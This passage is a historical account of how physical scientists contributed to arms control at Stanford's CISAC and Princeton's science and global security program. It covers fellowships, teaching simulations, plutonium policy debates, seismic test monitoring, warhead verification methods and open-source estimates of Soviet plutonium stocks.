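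The visits had little discernible effect on policy. North Korea tested what was probably a hydrogen bomb in 2017, and Hecker and Serbin complain that American policy toward the country seldom used sound technical analysis. North Korea also controlled what the visitors saw, and it has not let Hecker back since 2010. Still, the visits gave Washington information it could not easily get otherwise. They also turned Hecker into a hybrid expert, but this took a career at Los Alamos and then years of travel with Lewis and his colleagues, which no one-year fellowship could match.

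### The scientists who remain

At the 2009 party, Perry said he knew of nowhere else in the world that mixed political and physical scientists in this way, a claim that overlooks Harvard and Princeton. But he added, "I don't think we do it well enough." He thought the center had the right mixture of people but lacked the right process for making the best use of them, though he did not say what that process would be. He had little reason to invent a problem, since he was a former co-director speaking at a celebration.

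Scott Sagan, a political scientist who was co-director for a total of about 18 years, described a lack of support from the rest of the university. When a rival institution made him an offer around 1991, he asked people at Stanford whether he should take it. His colleagues at the center wanted him to stay. A dean told him that the Cold War was over, security problems were "done," and he should change fields. Another senior colleague suggested that interdisciplinary research might be easier elsewhere. Sagan's *Curriculum Vitae* (2026) lists him as an assistant professor of political science at the time. He already had the kind of departmental post that Drell was trying to get for others, so a physicist on a temporary fellowship would have had even more reason to worry.

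Few natural scientists now come to CISAC as fellows. Of the 13 fellows and visiting scholars it named for 2025–26, four were military officers and most of the rest were political scientists. None of the 13 biographies includes a degree or research career in natural science or engineering.

The years before and after that low point were not very different. CISAC named 13 people for 2024–25, including a technical AI safety researcher and a specialist in insect-borne disease. It again named 13 for 2026–27, including an epidemic modeler and a doctoral student in nuclear engineering who works on radiation detectors for arms control. Of these four, only the doctoral student works on the technology of nuclear weapons control, the subject for which Carnegie's money first brought scientists to Stanford.

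CISAC still offers a fellowship for natural scientists and engineers. In October 2025, Cooper (2025) shared the call for applicants through the physics department at the University of Illinois, in *The Center for International Security and Cooperation at Stanford Seeking Applicants*. But some of the newer fellowships are for people with a different background. For a project on AI and nuclear deterrence, the center wants someone with a relevant PhD, experience with experiments or behavioral data, and "an intuition for what AI can and can't do," a description a social scientist could meet.

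The senior posts were also short of scientists in 2025–26. Rodney Ewing, a geologist who studied radioactive waste, was the science co-director until he died in 2024, according to CISAC's *James Fearon to Co-Lead the Center for International Security and Cooperation*. His post seems to have stayed empty for more than two years, while two political scientists, Sagan and then Fearon, held the other co-directorship. At least two senior people had scientific training, though. Herbert Lin, a senior research fellow, trained as a physicist, and Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who supervises a fellowship on risky virology research, arrived in January 2026. Stanford appointed Lipsitch professor of medicine and of biology, with a senior fellowship at the center's parent institute (Stanford University, 2025).

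In November 2026 Stanford finally chose a successor to Ewing, Mykel Kochenderfer, who starts on January 1, 2027, according to the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Mykel Kochenderfer to Join the Center for International Security and Cooperation* (2026). Kochenderfer is an engineer whose research led to a system that keeps aircraft from colliding, and he now works on AI safety. Like Lipsitch, he is a professor in another part of the university, in his case the engineering school.

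## Teaching weapons science to students and officials

Stanford taught arms control to undergraduates for more than a decade before it had a center, and the course reached far more people than the science fellowships did. Few of these students would do original technical work on weapons. Their teachers had to decide how much science to teach people who might later negotiate a treaty, vote on one, or advise someone who did.

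### The Stanford course

Lewis traced the course to a talk he gave about the Vietnam War to several hundred employees on the lawn of Panofsky's accelerator laboratory. According to the transcript of CISAC's anniversary party, Panofsky told him afterward that they should soon bring this kind of knowledge to students. In *Arms Control course*, a memo to six colleagues he hoped would lecture, Lewis (1969) explained that the planners came from law, political science, history, electrical engineering and the accelerator laboratory. The class was probably first taught in the winter quarter of 1971. The planners scheduled the first lectures for that quarter, and transcripts from it survive, although CISAC dates the class to 1970.

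Lewis recalled that 300 students attended the course and that at one point it had 23 teachers. Barton remembered how they divided the work. Lewis taught deterrence theory, Drell and Panofsky nuclear weapons, and Barton nonproliferation and some of the institutions. Two historians, Peter Paret and Gordon Craig, covered subjects such as Europe and NATO. Joshua Lederberg, a geneticist from the medical school, lectured on chemical and biological weapons.

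In *Course Outline for Arms Control Course* (1969), Barton and Lewis planned to teach little weapons science. Of the 40 meetings in the first quarter, only about three had mainly technical titles. They assigned Panofsky twice as many lectures on the history of disarmament talks as on technology. In the second quarter, they wanted fewer lectures and more supervised work, with each student joining a section under a faculty member and writing a term paper. They assigned the first lecture on the consequences of a large nuclear war to an electrical engineer and the second to a political scientist.

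The course seems to have included somewhat more science. Lederberg gave two lectures on chemical and biological weapons instead of the planned one. In the second, *Emergent issues in arms control* (Lederberg, 1971), he compared arms control to electrical safety. Writing good safety rules requires knowing how thick the insulation on a wire must be, but the rules also depend on politics and on what precautions cost.

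Lederberg's best example concerned nerve gas. Gas from an Army test in Utah had killed several thousand sheep, and after the public outcry the Army put more work into handling chemical weapons safely. He thought this might be dangerous. Small countries and groups had so far avoided nerve gas partly because they were likely to kill themselves with it, and he expected the Army's safer methods to become public within five or ten years. To follow this argument, students needed to know enough chemistry and politics to understand why handling nerve gas was the obstacle and who would benefit from removing it.

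### Ten small warheads or one large one

Some of the arithmetic a policy student needs is fairly simple. In the 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union were both fitting missiles with several warheads, each able to hit a separate target. Suppose a missile can carry either one warhead of 1 megaton, equal to a million tons of TNT, or ten warheads of 100 kilotons each. The total yield is the same, but the ten smaller warheads destroy a much larger area by blast.

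Ten 100-kiloton warheads destroy about 2.15 times as much area as one 1-megaton warhead, because blast spreads in three dimensions while a city is more or less flat. The volume a blast fills by the time it falls to a given pressure at its edge is proportional to the yield, $Y$. Volume grows with the cube of the radius, so the radius of destruction grows as $Y^{1/3}$, and the area destroyed on the ground, which grows with the square of the radius, grows as $Y^{2/3}$. Each 100-kiloton warhead has a tenth of the yield of the 1-megaton warhead, so it destroys $0.1^{2/3}$, or about 0.215, of the area.

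The Franck Report estimated during the war that 20 kilotons would destroy three square miles. Starting from that estimate, the same rule gives about 41 square miles for the 1-megaton warhead and 88 for the ten smaller ones. This assumes that each warhead explodes at the best height for its yield and that the destroyed areas do not overlap, and it leaves out fire and fallout. For burns, the advantage of splitting the yield mostly disappears, because in clear air the area exposed to a given amount of heat grows roughly in proportion to the yield.

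Under a treaty that limited only total megatons, a country could therefore replace its large warheads with small ones, stay within the limit, and more than double the area it could destroy. It could even halve its megatonnage without reducing that area, since five 100-kiloton warheads cover slightly more area than one of 1 megaton. The number of warheads matters even more for attacks on missile silos, because silos are far enough apart that each one needs its own warhead. Ten accurate warheads on one missile can threaten ten of the other side's missiles, which gives both sides a reason to fire first in a crisis.

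Counting warheads partly solves both problems. A 1-megaton warhead would count the same as a 100-kiloton one, although it destroys 4.6 times the area. Warheads are also hard to count, because satellites can photograph silos but not the warheads under a missile's nose cone. SALT I, the first American-Soviet agreement on offensive missiles, limited launchers in 1972 and left both countries free to put more warheads on each missile.

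### Negotiating in class

Students in another Stanford course took up this problem before the next treaty, SALT II. Under Walter Falcon, some played American and Soviet negotiators, and others probably represented Congress and the government departments. Someone later told Barton that the students had solved the problem of multiple warheads long before the real negotiators got to it. The students had an easier task, however, because they could give up missiles without having to answer to the air force.

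Simulations later became the best-known part of the main course, now called International Security in a Changing World. In the version CISAC describes, up to 200 students write memoranda on their assigned country's goals and strategy, then spend three days in arms control talks. Stanford Magazine's *Training the Next Generation of Security Specialists* (2005) describes 198 students simulating a review of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The course's guest lecturers had included physicists, who explained uranium enrichment. Sagan played the North Korean leader and told his delegation to "confuse the Americans." One delegate reported selling $7.5 billion worth of plutonium to Iran and Libya from the balcony. The Yongbyon reactor's output was small, so North Korea might not have had that much plutonium to sell.

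The simulations do teach something about bargaining. Blacker, who taught the course with Sagan and Perry, said that undergraduates tend to argue passionately because they know so little, and that they learn negotiators aren't scored on rhetoric. A teaching assistant told The Stanford Daily that taking part in a simulation of the Iran nuclear talks had made the real agreement seem more surprising (*Stanford class simulates the Iran nuclear deal*, 2015).

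But students may also come away thinking that agreement is easier than it is. In a February 2024 simulation, delegations representing 18 countries agreed on a final document that called for talks on a ban on producing fissile material. In CISAC's *Bridging Divides*, Caleb Pomeroy, who played the Ukrainian president, noted that real diplomats had failed to reach consensus for more than a decade. The students had only a few days and faced no political consequences at home. An earlier exercise handled this better by including domestic politics. Stanford Magazine's *How the World Works* (2017) describes a student who negotiated an end to a naval confrontation between China and the United States, after which his president recalled him to Beijing because the public was rioting over the terms.

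Other universities borrowed from the course. The University System of Georgia's *Engaged Student Learning* describes a 14-country simulation that used Stanford's as a model. The Middlebury Institute in California runs a similar exercise over a whole semester. William Potter, who teaches it, told Middlebury that a former student led China's delegation to a 2023 treaty meeting.

The textbook probably had a wider reach. Barton and Weiler turned the Stanford lectures into the 444-page *International Arms Control* (1976), and Blacker and Duffy edited a longer second edition (Stanford Arms Control Group, 1984). Duffy said that courses across the English-speaking world used both editions, and CISAC calls the book the standard textbook on the subject. Neither gives figures, and both have an interest in the book's reputation, but there is no particular reason to doubt that many courses used it.

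### Short courses for officials

Lederberg doubted that Congress knew much about chemistry. In the first lecture, he told the class about a senator who had accused the Defense Department of stockpiling nerve gas for riot control, possibly confusing it with tear gas. Lederberg expected undergraduates to follow the technical points more easily than members of Congress, because the students had been in high school more recently.

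MIT brings congressional staff to campus every other year for two and a half days of lectures, according to the MIT Security Studies Program's *History*. The Frankel Foundation pays for the visits. More than 30 people from Congress and the executive branch came in April 2022, and most of what they heard was about politics. MIT News' *Congressional seminar introduces MIT faculty to 30 Washington staffers* describes four panels, on the international order, statecraft, China and nuclear weapons. Even the nuclear panel dealt mainly with questions like how deterrence changes when several countries have nuclear weapons. The visitors also toured Lincoln Laboratory, which does defense research, but a tour doesn't teach people to check technical calculations. The organizers aimed to get scholars and policymakers talking, which is realistic for two and a half days and helps aides know which experts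 to call when a bill comes up.

MIT also has a longer program for officials, Seminar XXI. Wolverton reports that it began in 1984 and adapts material from the university's graduate courses. MIT Seminar XXI's *Program Session Overview* lists five evenings and three weekends over nine months, with no grades. That gives officials enough time to question one another's assumptions, but the program covers foreign policy in general.

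The University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation (IGCC) teaches the technology in more depth. Its *Public Policy and Nuclear Threats Boot Camp* (2025) ran for 11 days in July, with sessions on how the United States maintains its warheads and how international inspectors monitor the production and use of nuclear fuel. Most sessions last about an hour and a half, which is long enough to explain what inspectors measure but probably too short for a beginner to work out how much material inspectors could miss.

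### The Princeton School

The Princeton School on Science and Global Security takes people who already know the science. According to the Program on Science and Global Security's *Princeton School on Science and Global Security* (2025), the school grew out of a 1989 meeting outside Moscow. Von Hippel and the Soviet physicist Roald Sagdeev had worried that Russia had no younger scientists who understood arms control. The current version of the school began online in 2020. In October 2025, 16 young scientists and engineers from eight countries came to Princeton for six days, and each presented research.

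The organizers pay for travel, and applicants need a background in science, engineering or mathematics. ICTP, the physics institute that hosted the 2026 school in Trieste, Italy, scheduled 45 minutes on nuclear weapons technology and 45 on the policy and politics of deterrence. A physicist can learn the vocabulary in that time, but the discussions may be more useful. Irving, who attended in 2023, recalls that each 20-minute talk was followed by 20 minutes for questions, and that people cared more about whether anyone could act on the research than about whether it was novel.

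One of the 2025 talks showed another difficulty in counting warheads. Inspectors could identify a warhead by the radiation it gives off, but countries will not allow measurements precise enough to reveal its design. Christopher Fichtlscherer, a physicist at MIT, found that with less precise detectors, a real warhead can fail the test because its material has aged, and a fake can pass. A treaty negotiator would want to know this, and finding it out required advanced training in physics.

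Robin Mentel, another participant, had written a doctoral thesis on the surroundings of young stars and turned to arms control after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Mentel now studies whether antineutrinos, particles that reactors emit, could show that weapons material has been removed from a submarine's reactor. The rules allow countries to exempt submarine fuel from inspection.

### What the students learned

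There is little good evidence that any of this teaching works. Lewis recalled that every student gave the Stanford course the top rating, which mostly shows that they liked it. Jessica McLaughlin, an engineering student, gave a more specific example at the anniversary party. She had taken a seminar of about ten students with May, then written a thesis under his supervision on how intelligence analysts should update their estimates, using the Iraq war as a case. Four years later she was building similar models as a management consultant. She had clearly learned a method and kept using it, but in a different field and after much closer supervision than students can get in a class of 200.

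The evidence on the Princeton School is mainly testimonials that Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security collected from participants. Mentel called the school "transformative" and wished it had lasted longer. Yacopo Damizia, a fusion researcher, attended in 2023 and returned in 2025 with a proposal for international inspection of fusion plants. His case is slightly better evidence, although he may already have been interested in such work.

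The earlier meetings have a stronger claim to lasting influence. Georgia Tech credits them with leading to the first independent arms control research center in Russia and the first university arms control program in China. The dates are consistent with this account for Russia, where the new Moscow center hosted the third meeting in 1991. But the attendees were already interested in the subject, and some might have founded a center anyway. As recently as 2021, the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2023) started a project to find out which ways of teaching nonproliferation work best.

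Teaching policy to scientists is probably a better way to produce hybrid experts than teaching physics to political science students. Work like Fichtlscherer's takes years of training in physics, which no course for political science students can replace. Scientists also need years to learn what governments will accept, as Hecker did in North Korea, but they can learn much of it while working on real problems.

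The Princeton School took only 16 people in 2025, and far more officials need to follow a technical argument than to produce one. An hour on blast areas would be enough for a Senate aide to see why a limit on megatons would fail. Officials who come to MIT already spend their careers on politics, so the university could reasonably devote one of its four panels to such calculations.

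## Princeton's research on plutonium and enriched uranium

The group that runs the Princeton School began with two physicists who were worried about plutonium. Harold Feiveson had worked at the government's Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, where he drafted the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's article on safeguards, the inspections and accounts that international officials use to check that a country is not diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons. He then wrote a doctoral thesis at Princeton, *Latent Proliferation*, about how quickly a country could turn civilian plutonium into bombs. On May 18, 1974, India tested a nuclear device using plutonium that the United States had helped its civilian program produce.

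Von Hippel joined Feiveson later that year or in 1975. Von Hippel and Kurokawa give both dates, and Princeton University counts the program from 1974. The physicist Robert Socolow, who ran Princeton's center for environmental studies, paid von Hippel for a year with $25,000 from a small foundation. By comparison, Harvard had received $3 million from Ford in 1973. Von Hippel was still finishing a project on reactor safety and thought he might work on plutonium part-time.

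Plutonium and highly enriched uranium are the hardest parts of a bomb to make. They are also easier to track than designs or expertise, because inspectors can weigh them and detect their radiation. Ted Taylor, a former weapons designer who came to Princeton as a visiting lecturer, believed that even a terrorist group might be able to build a bomb once it had plutonium. If he was right, the material was the best thing to control. Von Hippel later told a group of ambassadors, half joking, that abolishing nuclear weapons was easy in principle, since it only meant getting rid of about 2,000 tons of material.

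One of his doctoral students, Scott Kemp, found a weakness in this reasoning. Kemp argued that centrifuges have put highly enriched uranium within reach of almost any country, so the world now depends more on the taboo against nuclear weapons than on denying countries the technology. Centrifuges also make inspection harder. For example, nobody outside North Korea had noticed the centrifuge plant that Hecker saw there in 2010.

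### Plutonium as a reactor fuel

Ordinary reactors efficiently use only uranium-235, which is 0.7 percent of natural uranium. A breeder reactor turns the rest into plutonium and can make more fuel than it uses. Recovering the plutonium requires reprocessing the spent fuel. Leo Szilard invented the breeder in 1945, when physicists thought uranium was scarce. According to a presentation at the National Academies, he estimated that the United States could import enough uranium for only 2 gigawatts of ordinary reactors, or about two large plants. In the 1970s government planners again expected a shortage, because they projected about a thousand large reactors by 2000 and two thousand, mostly breeders, by 2010.

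Feiveson, von Hippel, Taylor and the energy analyst Robert Williams answered them in a 1976 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. They argued that the country should wait because breeders would turn a weapons material into a commercial fuel, and that it had time to wait because the growth projections were much too high.

They had a chance to test the second claim in 1977, when President Carter ordered a review of the breeder program. The federal energy agency chose mostly breeder supporters for the panel of about a dozen. It then let Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the environmental group Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), bring in a few critics, including von Hippel and Williams. When von Hippel asked an official for the basis of the government's projection, the official withdrew it. Later, in the lunch line, the official explained that Carter was "a little bit more antinuclear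 than Ford," so he had lowered the numbers a little.

The utilities had a similar projection, from a proprietary economic model with about a thousand parameters. Von Hippel could not inspect the model, but he guessed that its makers had fitted it to the past. For 50 years electricity use had grown about twice as fast as the economy. Williams knew why: the price of electricity had kept falling, so the share of national income that went to electricity stayed roughly constant. If $E$ is electricity use, $P$ its price after inflation and $Y$ the size of the economy, then $PE/Y$ was constant, and the growth rates had to satisfy

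$$g_E = g_Y - g_P.$$

Von Hippel found that the model was based on a falling electricity price. If the economy grows by 3.5 percent a year and the price falls by 3.5 percent a year, electricity use grows by 7 percent a year and reaches about 5.4 times its starting level in 25 years. With a flat price, use grows by 3.5 percent a year and reaches only 2.4 times that level. He asked the utility executives on the panel whether they expected the price to fall, and they said no, partly because their new nuclear plants were becoming so expensive.

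The majority endorsed the breeder anyway. The critics wrote a minority report, which the agency put at the bottom of a foot-high stack of paper, underneath the appendices. The critics made sure two people they knew on Carter's staff got copies. Carter then tried to stop a demonstration breeder in Tennessee and a nearly finished reprocessing plant in South Carolina.

The critics were right about the growth of nuclear power. The United States ended up with about 100 reactors, and utilities canceled about 120 more. The critics' effect on policy is harder to show. Carter had already made proliferation a campaign issue, and the team behind another critical study, funded by the Ford Foundation, briefed him in person. Von Hippel says he does not know how much credit his group deserves. Cost probably mattered more. Congress kept funding the breeder until 1983, when its estimated cost had risen fivefold.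 Reagan lifted Carter's ban on reprocessing but would not subsidize it, and the utilities decided that burying spent fuel would be cheaper.

Von Hippel had less success abroad. Carter organized an international evaluation of breeders and reprocessing, with officials from 40 countries, and von Hippel was a delegate. He went once and decided that nothing would come of it. The participants projected the equivalent of 1,600 to 4,000 large reactors worldwide by 2020, but the actual number that year was about 400. Von Hippel could have challenged these figures as he had in Washington, but he was in a different working group.

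A second American dispute provides better evidence of influence. Between 2005 and 2008, the Bush administration wanted to buy a large reprocessing plant from the French company AREVA, which claimed that reprocessing would cost less than storing spent fuel in dry casks. *Plutonium and Reprocessing of Spent Nuclear Fuel*, an earlier journal article by von Hippel, had argued that storage was cheaper and safer. During the dispute, he gave about 100 briefings, mostly to congressional staff. By von Hippel and Kurokawa's account, the decisive briefing was for the two senior members of the House subcommittee that controlled the funding. The Union of Concerned Scientists had hired a former Republican congressman to arrange it. Both members stopped supporting the plan, and it failed. This is still von Hippel's own account, but it identifies who changed their minds and what argument persuaded them.

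Some critics think the Princeton group exaggerated the danger of plutonium from power reactors, which is less suitable for weapons than plutonium made for them. The Science Council's *Bombs, reprocessing and reactor grade plutonium* calls the worry "overblown." But the United States exploded a device made of such plutonium in 1962, as PBS notes, and even the Science Council agrees that the material needs safeguards and that a government could misuse a reprocessing plant. These points are enough to support the case for delaying reprocessing, particularly since it also costs more.

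### Seismometers in Kazakhstan

In November 1983 von Hippel went to Moscow as chairman of the Federation of American Scientists. Soviet scientists alarmed by Reagan's plan for missile defense had written an open letter to their colleagues abroad, and the federation had replied. The Soviet group's leader, Yevgeny Velikhov, was a fusion physicist who had often visited Princeton's fusion laboratory, and he met the Americans at the airport in a Princeton tie. In CNDSI's *Interview with Frank von Hippel* (2026), part of a Columbia University oral history project, von Hippel explains that fusion was the most open field of physics because nobody expected it to make money soon. The Americans did not know whether Velikhov had any influence until Mikhail Gorbachev took power in 1985 and they learned that Velikhov was advising him.

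Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests that August. The Reagan administration refused to join him, and its officials suggested that the Soviet Union might be cheating with small tests in Kazakhstan. In October Velikhov proposed to von Hippel that outsiders come and check. Von Hippel found three candidates: an international group of parliamentarians, the U.S. Geological Survey, and Cochran's group, the NRDC. Only the NRDC remained, because the parliamentarians could not take part unless the United States joined the moratorium and the administration would not let the Geological Survey participate.

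Opponents of a test ban argued that the Soviet Union could hide a test by waiting for an earthquake. In September 1979, a seismic array in Norway had recorded a Soviet test and an earthquake at the same time. At frequencies between 1.2 and 3.2 hertz, its record shows only the earthquake. Between 3.2 and 5.2 hertz, where the earthquake's signal is weaker, the record also shows a spike from the test, which took place in Kazakhstan and had a yield of about half a kiloton, a few percent of the Hiroshima bomb's. Von Hippel explained this to Gorbachev in July 1986 with an overhead projector.

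American seismologists were already in Kazakhstan by then. They had moved so quickly that Gorbachev consulted the Politburo, the top Soviet decision-making body, only after they arrived. When its hardliners objected, Gorbachev suggested dropping the project, but according to von Hippel and Kurokawa, Velikhov told him the Americans were already there.

In August the House of Representatives voted to halt American tests above 1 kiloton if the Soviet Union did the same. The monitoring probably helped the measure pass, since its sponsor, Edward Markey, had held up the first seismogram in the chamber. But Gorbachev resumed testing in February 1987, and Congress did not force a halt to American tests until October 1992, after the Soviet Union had dissolved. A treaty banning all tests followed in 1996. It has never entered into force, but only North Korea has broken it since 1998, according to *How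 Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026).

Von Hippel's main role was to bring people together. Cochran was independently working on a similar proposal, and his group raised the $1 million for it. Von Hippel suspects that the Soviet scientists chose him to address Gorbachev because his title, "Chairman of the Federation of American Scientists," made him sound like the head of all American scientists. He also admits that, like many academics, he tends to think the job is done once the article comes out. Velikhov and Cochran were better at publicity.

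Velikhov was so impressed by the speed of American fundraising that he set up an international foundation in Moscow, with von Hippel on the board. The foundation was a disappointment, and its American members left after a couple of years because Velikhov would not dismiss a deputy they believed to be corrupt.

### A warhead in the Black Sea

In 1987 von Hippel and Roald Sagdeev, a Soviet space scientist, began a joint study of how to detect warheads and verify their destruction. Von Hippel wanted a way to verify that countries were destroying warheads as well as missiles. The Soviet government wanted to limit American nuclear cruise missiles at sea, but American negotiators said no one could tell them apart from conventional ones. Gorbachev had announced that Soviet scientists could detect warheads from a long distance, after Velikhov passed on a colleague's idea without checking it. Sagdeev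 thought the idea was nonsense and wanted to find out what was possible.

Cochran proposed a demonstration, and on July 5, 1989, the Soviet navy let both groups take measurements on the cruiser *Slava*, which carried a nuclear-armed cruise missile. A Soviet helicopter picked up neutrons from the warhead's plutonium at 70 meters. The Americans put a gamma-ray detector directly on the launch tube for tens of minutes and recorded the energies of the radiation. (Von Hippel told Kurokawa that this was the last stop on a tour of Soviet weapons sites, but von Hippel and colleagues now put it first, which fits better with his memory of swimming near one of the sites in mid-July.)

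The experiment supported the Soviet position, at least for missiles on deck, but did not change the American position much. The START treaty left these missiles out, and the two governments settled for a separate limit of 880 each and an annual exchange of numbers.

A separate series of workshops, on what to do with surplus warheads, led almost by accident to a larger result. At one that von Hippel helped organize in Washington in October 1991, the MIT physicist Thomas Neff suggested to a senior Soviet nuclear official that his country dilute the uranium from the warheads and sell it as reactor fuel. Over two decades Russia diluted 500 tons of uranium from about 20,000 warheads and earned roughly $17 billion. The diluted uranium supplied about half the fuel for American reactors. Von Hippel's contribution was to help bring Neff and the official together.

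### Confirming a warhead without seeing inside

Any precise inspection of a warhead risks revealing its design. Yulii Khariton, who had led the design of the first Soviet bomb, had objected to the gamma-ray measurement because he feared the Americans would work out the warhead's design from it. Weapons designers at Livermore proved him right when they calculated the radiation various designs would give off and found one that matched the measurement fairly well.

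One solution is to measure only totals. In the 1990s von Hippel proposed that the United States declassify the average amounts of plutonium and uranium in its warheads. Inspectors could then count a mixed batch of warheads going into a dismantling plant and check that the right amount of material came out. A government review found the averages safe to release, but the government did not release them. The weapons laboratories argued that terrorists with stolen plutonium might realize they had enough for two bombs. Von Hippel had already published his own estimates a month before he joined the White House staff.

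More recently, Alexander Glaser, Sébastien Philippe and their colleagues at Princeton have worked on a way for an inspector to learn only whether a warhead is genuine. They borrow an idea from cryptography, the zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose both countries accept that one warhead is real, perhaps because the inspector picked it at random from a deployed missile. The host country secretly gives each detector a starting count, chosen so that radiation from a real warhead will bring every detector to the same total. If the inspected object matches the reference warhead, all the detectors reach that total and the inspector learns nothing about the design; otherwise, some end too high or too low.

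The host might try to cheat by choosing starting counts that suit a fake. To prevent this, the host prepares two sets of detectors, and the inspector decides at random which set to use on the reference warhead and which on the other object. A cheating host has a one-in-two chance of escaping detection each time, so the chance of escaping five times in a row is $1/2^5$, or about 3 percent.

The method still needs a trustworthy reference, and warheads change as they age, a problem Fichtlscherer studied with simpler detectors. No treaty has yet required countries to dismantle warheads under inspection, so no government has had to decide whether it trusts the method enough to use it.

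### A treaty to stop production

A ban on making fissile material for weapons is simpler to verify, because inspectors can watch plants instead of warheads. Eisenhower proposed one in 1956, when the United States had far more material than the Soviet Union, and the Soviet government refused. In the early 1980s, when a popular movement was calling for a freeze on nuclear weapons, von Hippel looked for a part of the freeze he could analyze. He estimated both countries' plutonium stocks from public evidence and found they were now huge and comparable, so a halt would no longer favor one side. He published the argument with David Albright and Barbara Levi in Scientific American in 1985. Soviet censors kept it out of the Russian edition for almost two years, until Velikhov told them Gorbachev had approved it.

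In 1989 von Hippel told Congress that the Soviet Union was producing several tons of plutonium a year, and that inspectors could verify a halt with an uncertainty of less than a ton a year, under 1 percent of the Soviet stock. Frank Gaffney, a former Reagan official, replied that an uncertainty of one ounce would be too much for him. At 3 kilograms per warhead, a figure the Princeton group has used, a ton is enough for about 330 warheads. Von Hippel had the stronger argument, because 330 warheads would have made little difference between two countries with tens of thousands each. That number would matter a great deal between India and Pakistan, so a treaty that included them would need much tighter accounting.

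The United States and Russia both stopped producing plutonium for weapons. In 1989 Velikhov took von Hippel and other Americans to Ozersk, a closed city in the Urals, to show them that the Soviet Union was shutting down plutonium reactors. In 1994, when von Hippel was working at the White House, the two governments agreed to stop using new plutonium in weapons. The visit can't have started this process, because military reprocessing at Ozersk had ended in 1987, but it may have made the agreement easier. Three Russian reactors kept running because nearby cities needed their heat and electricity. The Pentagon favored converting them to weapon-grade uranium fuel, which would have meant shipping enough for 160 bombs across Russia every year. Von Hippel fought this plan, and in 1999 the United States agreed to pay for coal plants instead. The last reactor closed in 2010.

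Formal negotiations on the worldwide treaty had still not begun by early 2020. They were supposed to take place at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, where any of the 65 members can block progress. At first Russia and China also wanted talks on weapons in space, which the United States opposed. Later Pakistan held out because it wanted to catch up with India's plutonium stock. Pakistan's objection is much the same as the Soviet one in 1956, since a ban on new production preserves whatever lead the other side already has.

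Von Hippel had tried to deal with this in 1993, when he promoted the treaty in Islamabad and New Delhi. Indian officials told him they were worried about China, so he and Shen Dingli, a former Princeton fellow, arranged a meeting of all three countries in Shanghai. The Chinese told the Indians and Pakistanis to talk to each other, and the Indians wanted to discuss American hypocrisy. Two more meetings followed, but by his own account they "did not accomplish much."

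Working in government did not help von Hippel much either. He and Kurokawa write that National Security Council staff kept him away from arms control and "forgot" to invite him to meetings. He did help shut down an experimental breeder reactor in Idaho in 1994. Its supporters told him that closing it would cost more than running it, because unloading the fuel would take more than three years. He added up their figures and found that they planned to remove more fuel than the reactor held, and they admitted that they meant to keep refilling it. He also tried to talk Britain out of opening a new reprocessing plant, and the president's science adviser read his memo to a British minister over the telephone. Britain still opened the plant, which bankrupted its owner.

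### How the program kept going

Princeton's program has stayed small, with one or two postdoctoral fellows at a time in von Hippel's day. He calls the training an apprenticeship, in which fellows stay for two years or longer and write papers with senior researchers. He says fellows at Harvard and Stanford instead bring their own projects, usually stay for a year and meet the faculty mainly at seminars. He is comparing his own program with its rivals, but his description of Stanford fits what Berezin found there in 1989.

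Sagdeev suggested a joint journal in the early 1980s, and the publisher first approached Drell, Panofsky and Perry at Stanford, who recommended von Hippel as someone from the next generation. *Science & Global Security* began publication in 1989, and Feiveson edited it for more than 20 years. The Soviet scientists feared that their government would make them submit propaganda, so they asked the American editors to keep a veto over Soviet articles. The program's own members have also used the journal to publish work too technical for a policy magazine, and von Hippel alone has written more than 20 articles for it.

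In 2006 he and José Goldemberg, a Brazilian physicist and former science minister, started the International Panel on Fissile Materials with money from the MacArthur Foundation. Many of its members had been fellows or visitors at Princeton. When the Bush administration proposed a production ban without any verification, the panel wrote its own draft treaty under Arend Meerburg, a retired Dutch ambassador who had trained as a physicist. The Netherlands and Japan submitted it to the Geneva conference in 2009. Governments never negotiated over the draft, but few university groups get a treaty in front of them at all. The panel's reports also gave local critics of reprocessing in Britain, France and Japan something to cite. Britain decided in 2011 to end its program, but France and Japan continued theirs.

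The South Asia work lasted longer than the failed meetings. Von Hippel met Zia Mian, a Pakistani physicist, at an arms control course in Pakistan in 1993, and Mian came to Princeton in 1997. Since 1998 the program has brought Mian together with physicists from India, including Ramamurthi Rajaraman and M.V. Ramana, and from Pakistan, including A.H. Nayyar, to study the region's arms race. Von Hippel considers the senior physicists important voices for restraint in their own countries, though he does not cite a decision they changed.

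Feiveson and von Hippel ran the program until 2006. The astrophysicist Christopher Chyba then directed it for ten years, although von Hippel omits him when describing the succession in his oral history. Mian and Glaser, who both first came to Princeton as young researchers, have run it together since 2016.

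## Studying secret weapons programs from public evidence

Von Hippel could say that the American and Soviet plutonium stocks were comparable only because he had found a way to estimate the Soviet one, which was a state secret. This is open-source analysis, the study of a weapons program using only public evidence. Analysts look for a physical trace that a government can't hide, such as a gas in the air or a hole in the ground, and work out what could have produced it. Then they estimate how wrong their answer might be and publish the calculation. Publishing it matters more for outsiders than for officials, because outsiders can't ask readers to trust secret evidence.

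Physicists and political scientists at Cornell did an early study of this kind during the Vietnam War, as the first research project of the university's Peace Studies Program. *The Air War in Indochina*, published in 1972, used open sources to study the American bombing and the civilians it harmed. Unusually for the time, it also covered long-term damage to the environment. The group opposed the war, so readers had some reason to suspect them of choosing numbers to suit their case. But instructors at American military academies were still assigning the book in this century, which suggests that people with no sympathy for the group's politics found it reliable.

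### Soviet plutonium in the air

When uranium-235 atoms split, about 0.3 percent of the fissions produce krypton-85, a radioactive gas with a half-life of nearly 11 years. The gas stays in the reactor fuel until reprocessing breaks the fuel open and releases it. Because krypton hardly reacts with anything, it then stays in the atmosphere until it decays. Krypton-85 from Soviet reprocessing therefore spread beyond the country's borders, even though the Soviet Union could hide its production records.

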